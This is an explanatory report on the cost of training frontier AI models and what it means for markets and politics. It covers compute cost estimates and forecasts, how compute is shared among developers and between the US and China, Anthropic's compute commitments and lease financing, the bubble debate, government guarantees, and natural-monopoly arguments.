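# The Economic and Political Consequences of AGI-Level Training Budgets

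## How much does it cost to train the most advanced AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several rivals are trying to build it, mainly by training ever larger models with ever more computing power. A decade ago, the most expensive training run cost less than a million dollars. The most expensive known run now costs hundreds of millions, according to data charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The companies have committed far larger sums to data centres for later runs.

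Training is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on its training data and on practice tasks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. Both use compute, which means computing power and the chips that supply it. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. Training it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Institute for Progress calculates that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to perform that many operations.

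*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, a Fortune article (Meyer, 2024), briefly mentions three claims about spending on this scale. The first is that such budgets concentrate capability, and with it power, in the few organisations that can afford them. The second is that AGI will meet political resistance if it threatens employment. The third is that AGI's benefits could be large enough to justify training budgets that look outlandish today. The claims are connected, since an AGI valuable enough to repay a vast budget would probably do a great deal of work that people are now paid to do. How plausible each claim is depends partly on the size of the budget, and published figures for that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

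### Three ways to count the bill

Estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The narrowest cover only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Broader estimates cover all research compute, including experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Capital expenditure on data centres is broader still, because the buildings and chips used for training and research also handle customers' requests and outlast any single model.

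### The final training run

A developer that buys chips for a training run still owns them when the run ends. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore charged each run only with the value that its chips lost along the way, plus the electricity. This is the amortised training cost. The researchers, from Stanford University and the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, reasoned that chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive. They set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip at about 72% of its price after twelve months. In simplified form, their formula for the hardware is:

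amortised cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × (hours of use per chip ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chips lose value (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). A run that occupies its chips for 90 days uses up about 8% of their value.

The team applied the method to models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original version, which covered 45 models; a later revision kept 41. In both versions, the amortised cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in the revision. GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced model, at about $40 million, ahead of Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. As a check, the researchers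 repeated the exercise with cloud rental prices for chips. The growth rate hardly changed, at 2.5 times a year, but the individual costs were about twice as high, so the trend is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single model.

GPT-4's estimated cost also depends heavily on the definition used. Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortised hardware cost at $90 million, including the experiments that preceded the final run, and the price of buying all the chips at $800 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the training cost at "more than" $100 million. These numbers do not contradict one another. The amortised figure is the right one for judging whether a model earns back its cost, while the purchase price is closer to what a newcomer without chips would have to raise.

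Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates higher current growth rates. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. The two rates are consistent, because chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023, and 5 divided by 1.49 is roughly 3.4. They differ from the 2024 result at least partly because Cottier and colleagues studied a different group of models, which went back to 2016 and included systems of every kind, such as game-playing programs.

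A cost that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year rises tenfold in about 2.6 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 2.4). At a factor of 3.5 a year, it takes about 1.8 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3.5). Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies the cost by about 6,300 and the higher rate by about 276,000.

What does the most expensive run cost now? By July 2026 the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database stood at roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4, as Poleg reports, which means something like $400 million in 2023 dollars. A rough calculation from the other direction gives a similar answer. The largest run that Epoch AI has identified by name is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars like this:

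cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × rental price per chip-hour

Training Grok 4 would cost about $1.1 billion at rental prices, assuming chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, run at a quarter of that peak and rent for $2 an hour each. All three figures are within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. Amortised cost is usually about half the rental cost, which gives an estimate of about $550 million.

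A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is a doubling each year, which is slower than either trend. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced an eighteenfold rise. Costs may have grown more slowly than the trend lines suggest, or the data may be missing the most expensive runs. The second explanation is at least plausible, because Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little information on closed models after early 2025. The $400 million figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

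### Research compute

The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on making models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, which allowed the same calculation. Final runs made up roughly 23% of research compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The estimates have wide margins of error, but the share was small at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and business model.

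The rest goes to testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic training data and training models that stay in the laboratory. Much of this work is meant to catch problems before a long run, because a flawed recipe would waste everything spent on that run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes such experiments as essential before a company commits to a large run. Older estimates probably understated how much compute this work uses. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, whereas OpenAI's accounts for 2024 suggest a factor of about ten for the company as a whole.

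Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. These figures exclude staff costs. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of total development costs.

### Data centres

A typical AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spreading the construction cost over the life of the equipment brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. This figure depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. Epoch AI calculates $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. At $8.5 billion a year, a training run that used the whole centre for three months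 would cost a little over $2 billion.

The largest data centres are now approaching a gigawatt of power. Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. Part of that pays for leases and power contracts that will only deliver capacity later. Epoch AI expected total AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP).

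Developers that rent their chips pay this cost continuously, for training and inference together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments for future compute at roughly $800 billion.

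### How the forecasts of 2024 have fared

Meyer's article collected three predictions that can now be checked. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In a 2024 interview that The Decoder summarised, he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. By the end of 2024, the estimate for 2025 had fallen to a few billion dollars, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

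The $10 billion figure was more than ten times too high as a forecast of the cost of a final training run, based on the known data. A secret run of that size is hard to believe, since it would have occupied a one-gigawatt data centre for about fourteen months. The figure was much closer as a forecast of spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, according to press reports, and research may have accounted for close to $10 billion of that. If the figure refers to the cost of hardware and buildings, the industry passed it some time ago.

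Epoch AI projected that the hardware cost of the most expensive model would reach $140 billion by 2030. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", and the range around it was very wide. From $400 million in mid-2026, growth of 3.5 times a year would lead to about $60 billion by mid-2030, and growth of 2.4 times a year to about $13 billion. The cost of the final training run is thus below the projected path, though the gap would be smaller if the true starting point is higher than the known one. A figure of $140 billion looks more plausible for a data centre. Epoch AI later found that a single leading site could soon cost as much as $200 billion, as ITPro reported in *$200 billion to build a data center?*.

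Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that one training run could in theory cost more than the entire US GDP around the mid-2030s. His estimate has held up well. If the cost of a run starts at $400 million and grows 3.5 times a year, it would pass today's US GDP of somewhat more than $30 trillion in about nine years, in 2035. But Heim offered the calculation as a reason to expect the trend to break, and said that a run costing even 1% of GDP would have to produce a very capable model. At the same growth rate, a run would cost that much around the end of 2031. Global AI capital expenditure is already about three times 1% of US GDP, but it pays for many models and for serving the customers of more than one company.

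### Why AGI has no agreed price

These trends record what developers have spent, but they don't show what AGI would cost, because nobody knows how much compute a system would need to do every cognitive task a human can do. People also disagree about which tasks count and how well a system would have to perform them. Better methods also reduce the compute that any given ability requires. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of obtaining a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

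The best-known attempt to derive a figure is the "biological anchors" method, which Ajeya Cotra set out in a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report covers transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is close to AGI but not identical. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Another is the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size fall between these two and vary with how much experience the network needs to learn. Cotra weighted the anchors, allowed for cheaper chips and better algorithms, and assumed that spending on a single training run could grow to 1% of US GDP. The median estimate for when the required compute would become affordable was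 about 2050. In 2022 Cotra revised it to about 2040.

Dividing any such compute requirement by the number of operations a dollar buys gives its cost. The chip and rental figures used above for Grok 4 give about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

| Compute required | Price of the run | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a human lifetime) | about $2 million | GPT-4 used some twenty times as much |
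| 10²⁷ FLOP | about $2 billion | twice the compute of Grok 4 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | about $2 trillion | about 7% of US GDP |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (evolution) | about $2 × 10²³ | some two billion times the world's yearly output |

Developers long ago passed the lowest anchor, a human lifetime's worth of computation, and GPT-4 was not AGI, so that amount was evidently not enough with the methods of 2023. The highest anchor is out of reach at any conceivable budget. The estimates in between still range from billions of dollars to trillions and beyond, because the price rises in proportion to the computation required. Some critics reject biology as a starting point altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that machines need not acquire an ability by the route that biology took or with a similar amount of computation, in which case the anchors are of little use for estimating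 the requirement. The table also covers only one successful run at rental prices. If final runs remain about a tenth of research compute, getting to AGI would cost about ten times as much.

### Why spending cannot keep growing at this rate

Whatever AGI costs, training budgets cannot keep tripling or quadrupling each year for long in an economy that grows by a few percent. So far the leading developers have been able to expand by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's stock and keep outgrowing it at that rate, their share will double in about two and a half years and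 reach roughly 80% within five.

After that they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Even if chips improve steadily, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year to keep quadrupling their compute. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $16 trillion in 2031, about half of today's US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

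Progress would continue if spending slowed, because a constant budget still adds chips to the stock for years, the chips get better, and researchers can train new models on a fixed amount of compute. But the growth in scale that has driven most of the progress so far would weaken. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, similarly judged the path of investment unsustainable without significant productivity gains. The estimates it surveyed of AI's contribution to productivity growth ranged from 0.5% to 10% a year. Productivity gains also tend to lag behind costs, so whoever finances the build-out may have to bear those costs for years before the gains arrive, if they do.

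## Who can pay these budgets, and who bears the risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that runs their models and rent most of it from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The cloud companies pay for the chips up front, and the developers commit to renting them for years. Both have begun to raise very large sums from lenders and shareholders to fund this.

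### Which companies hold the compute

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover all the compute that the five developers with the most compute used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate divided by 16 million, Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips then in operation worldwide.

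| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

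The five add up to about 38%. The world total is uncertain because it depends on how long new chips take to install. If they took six months to come into use instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five used about half. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 18% under the central estimate, in line with Epoch AI's May estimate of 15% to 20%. The remaining compute probably went to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to older uses such as choosing what appears in social media feeds.

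OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's illustration, in which their joint share doubles from 20% in about two and a half years, rests on a simple formula. With their compute growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

Setting the share to 40% gives t = ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. The time is shorter with newer figures. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that world capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because a dollar buys more computing each year, it is still fair to assume that their combined capacity quadruples annually. At those rates their share doubles in 1.6 years, and after 3.7 years they would need every AI chip in the world. Google and Meta will not give up their chips, so growth at Anthropic,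 OpenAI or both has to slow before the end of the decade.

Some compute has moved towards the developers with the most customers. In 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025.

### The United States and China

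The division between countries is more lopsided. Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 900 at OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. It costs about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly twice as much as a typical one-gigawatt centre would at OpenAI's efficiency. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

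China lacks parts more than money. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor, and US export controls restrict what Huawei can buy abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it gets no foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Smugglers also bring in finished chips. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

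Chinese developers also have less income to spend. The country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and part of that comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. But even with unlimited funds, a Chinese developer would struggle to buy enough chips, whereas an American developer is limited more by how much outside financing it can raise.

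### How Anthropic spends ahead of its income

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to publish a prospectus before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reviews the October version. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on its own equipment. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, after raising $65 billion in May. It also reported a net loss of about $80 billion, but nearly all of that was an accounting effect. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the notes gained value as the company did.

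Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. That was about $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue then reached $17 billion, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Compute spending rose to almost $10 billion in the third quarter, which reduced revenue per dollar of compute to roughly $1.70. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

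In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss. One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The other was $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year ones. The short-term contracts made up about half the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic could have had that capacity for less if it had ordered earlier.

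That is a strong reason to sign long contracts, and Anthropic has signed many. Published totals range from about $630 billion to $900 billion because they cover different contracts at different dates. Tully's $630 billion is the sum of seven agreements for cloud services and equipment leases in the October prospectus. About 70% of it, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion, also from October, covers all compute commitments. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion, covering all purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The early November total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic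 Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Some of these contracts bind Anthropic more tightly than others. It owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that it pays only as the suppliers deliver. The SpaceX agreement is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

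The payments also stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic expects to owe $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for those first twelve months. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year.

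Anthropic has time to increase its revenue to meet these payments. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these sums would cover more than two years of committed payments even if the company had no revenue, provided it had no other costs.

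The customers have made no matching promise and, as Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, can leave at any time. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, and a product this new has little history of demand on which to base them.

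### Borrowing against a lease

Anthropic has also arranged to lease chips that it could not have bought. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how it obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, buys the chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the chips. They lend the money in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the hardware that secures it.

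The debt comes in three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | ahead of B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | ahead of B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers the A1 and A2 lenders' remaining shortfall, reportedly up to $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips sold for half that, $17.25 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would be $12.75 billion short. Broadcom would pay them the difference, and the B lenders would lose everything. The B lenders would recover money only if the chips sold for more than $30 billion, or 87% of the amount borrowed.

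The guarantee makes the loan much cheaper. The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Some of that gap exists because the A2 lenders are repaid earlier, so the saving is an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth.

The buildings have similar backing. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that they will lease to Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. The lenders there still charge 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

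Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for this programme, even though Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year when it announced the plan. The B lenders took the risk without a guarantee. But Broadcom backs 87% of the chip debt, so the deal is better evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom than in Anthropic. A developer without a supplier to back its debt would presumably have to pay more or borrow less.

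It is also unclear how far the method can grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028, for customers including OpenAI. At the price of the first deal, that would take up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of that debt, it would be liable for around $600 billion, and lenders might well doubt that it could pay.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

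OpenAI committed itself earlier and on a larger scale. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and OpenAI expects it to reach the low double digits in 2027. The $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 was about twice its annualised revenue in February. Amodei complained in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", which most listeners took to mean OpenAI. For a while investors seemed to agree, and in April 2026 Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued instead that Altman had judged demand correctly and that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating it. The $5 billion of short-term compute suggests that Kim was at least partly right. Still, ordering far too much is the more serious mistake, because the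 company may not survive it, whereas ordering too little means losing margin and some customers.

The cloud companies are much richer, but their spending is catching up with the cash they generate. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a rise from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations grew by 23%. On those trends, which run to early 2026, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026.

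Of the five companies, Oracle had already passed the crossover and Amazon was reaching it in the spring. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash. All five remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over several years, although the companies pay for it at once. Several have already raised outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling equity and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. FactSet (2026) describes a wider shift towards debt, share sales and leases.

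Analysts do not expect this pace to last. The forecasts that Vanguard charts rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Once developers could no longer take a larger share of this spending, it would have to double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute. But the forecasters have a poor record. They raised their 2026 forecast from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

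### Who loses if revenue disappoints

If Anthropic could no longer pay, its shareholders would lose first, and since November they have included the general public. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US indexes stood at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The B lenders would lose next, followed by Broadcom and Google as guarantors. The cloud companies would be left with data centres built for Anthropic. Its duty to pay for unused capacity protects them if it changes its plans, but gives them little protection if it goes bankrupt.

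Several of these companies would lose in more than one way. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, a stake worth roughly $74 billion on paper by spring 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both the value of its shares and a major customer. Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee just when demand for its chips was falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the protection is weakest when it is needed.

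Banks, insurers and private-credit funds hold much of the debt, so some of the losses would reach savers and policyholders who never chose to invest in AI. Lenders who are repaid first and have a solvent guarantor are well protected if one developer fails, but much less so if demand for AI falls everywhere, because the resale price of chips would collapse too.

### Is it a bubble?

Those who call the boom a bubble mean that companies are building more than their customers will ever pay for. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* made this case in early 2026, when direct AI revenue covered only about 15% of AI capital expenditure. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia had calculated that the industry needed to earn $600 billion a year to justify its infrastructure, but it was earning $50 billion to $100 billion. Dubach added that inference costs were falling so fast that current chips could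 become obsolete before their owners had written them off.

Recent figures weaken the revenue part of this argument. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI. The first figure equals about 7% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure for 2025, and the second about 14% of the total for 2026, so the share roughly doubled even as spending surged. The share is still low, and how much revenue would repay these sums is a larger question, but one would expect the share to fall if customers were losing interest.

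The chips have also not become obsolete early. The hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in 2026, because demand grew faster than supply. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone used for years. However, the shortage of chips is weaker evidence of lasting demand than it looks, because developers are among the biggest users of compute. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. Investors pay for much of that work in the hope of future income, so part of the shortage would disappear if they lost confidence.

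Developers also face pressure on prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Kong said that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said open-weight models were up to 50 times cheaper for many routine tasks. If these models take over everyday work, the leading developers could miss their revenue forecasts even if total use of AI soars.

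On balance, the boom looked less like a bubble in late 2026 than it had in January, since customers were paying for the capacity and wanted more. But it had also become more fragile, because Anthropic's commitments depend on years of further growth. A slowdown to, say, 20% a year would be harmless to most companies but could leave Anthropic unable to pay.

### The dispute over government support

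Taxpayers could also bear some of the risk. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's chips. After a hostile reaction, Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it.

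Governments can also help in other ways. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories, which it regarded as a separate question. A few weeks earlier, the company had also asked the administration to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, servers and electrical grid equipment.

Much like Broadcom's guarantee, a federal one would make loans cheaper and move the possible loss to the guarantor. Broadcom sells more chips in return, but taxpayers would get only indirect benefits, such as a larger lead over China or power lines that stay useful whatever happens to the developers. Critics object that companies take bigger risks when someone else covers the losses.

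Sacks's argument is convincing if a single developer fails. It is weaker if demand falls across the industry, because that would hurt all five developers at once, along with the suppliers that guarantee their debt and the insurers that hold that debt. A government might then find it hard not to intervene, whatever it had promised. Lenders who expect such a rescue have reason to charge less today than the risk warrants.

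## Does the cost of training keep competitors out?

When Sacks ruled out a bailout, he assumed that other developers would replace one that failed. That assumption holds only if the market can support several companies with frontier models. Some economists and legal scholars doubt that it can, because each generation of models costs more to develop than the last. Others reply that rivals keep matching the best models within months and for much less money.

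### What makes a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms. High fixed costs combined with low running costs often produce this pattern. Suppose that developing a model costs F and each answer costs c. One firm then spends F + c(Q₁ + Q₂) to serve everyone, while two firms with equally good models spend 2F + c(Q₁ + Q₂).

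By this test alone, nearly every software product and every novel would be a natural monopoly. In practice, the size of F matters relative to the cost of serving customers and the revenue they bring in. A single firm can also lose its advantage when it runs out of capacity. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the first factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one at least as cheaply as the first firm could.

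### The case for concentration

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. As Goldstein and Salib summarise the argument, training is expensive but answering a query is cheap, so the average cost of a query falls as a product gains users. The most popular product also collects the most user data, which its developer can use to improve the product and attract more users.

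Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also point to economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. They divide the cost of a model into pre-training (producing a general model), fine-tuning (adapting it to a particular use) and running it. Pre-training is by far the largest fixed cost. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday or give health advice, so a firm that has paid for pre-training can enter another line of business for little more than the cost of fine-tuning.

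Newcomers also have trouble getting researchers and training data. Good researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a new company has to pay a premium to hire them. Many publishers now block crawlers, the programs that collect training text from websites. In one count that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms, and xAI can train on posts from X.

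The supply of chips was more concentrated than the supply of models. Nvidia controlled an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to stifle OpenAI. AI developers have since become less dependent on single suppliers. Anthropic buys computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Google's TPUs compete with Nvidia's chips. But a handful of cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a newcomer usually has to rent from firms that sell rival models or own shares in a rival.

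Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a single leader, GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers. The top model would have beaten the fourth-ranked one in only 58% of such comparisons, and prices barely covered running costs. This did not reassure Korinek and Vipra, because the companies behind the early digital platforms had also competed at a loss for years, until most of them gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices.

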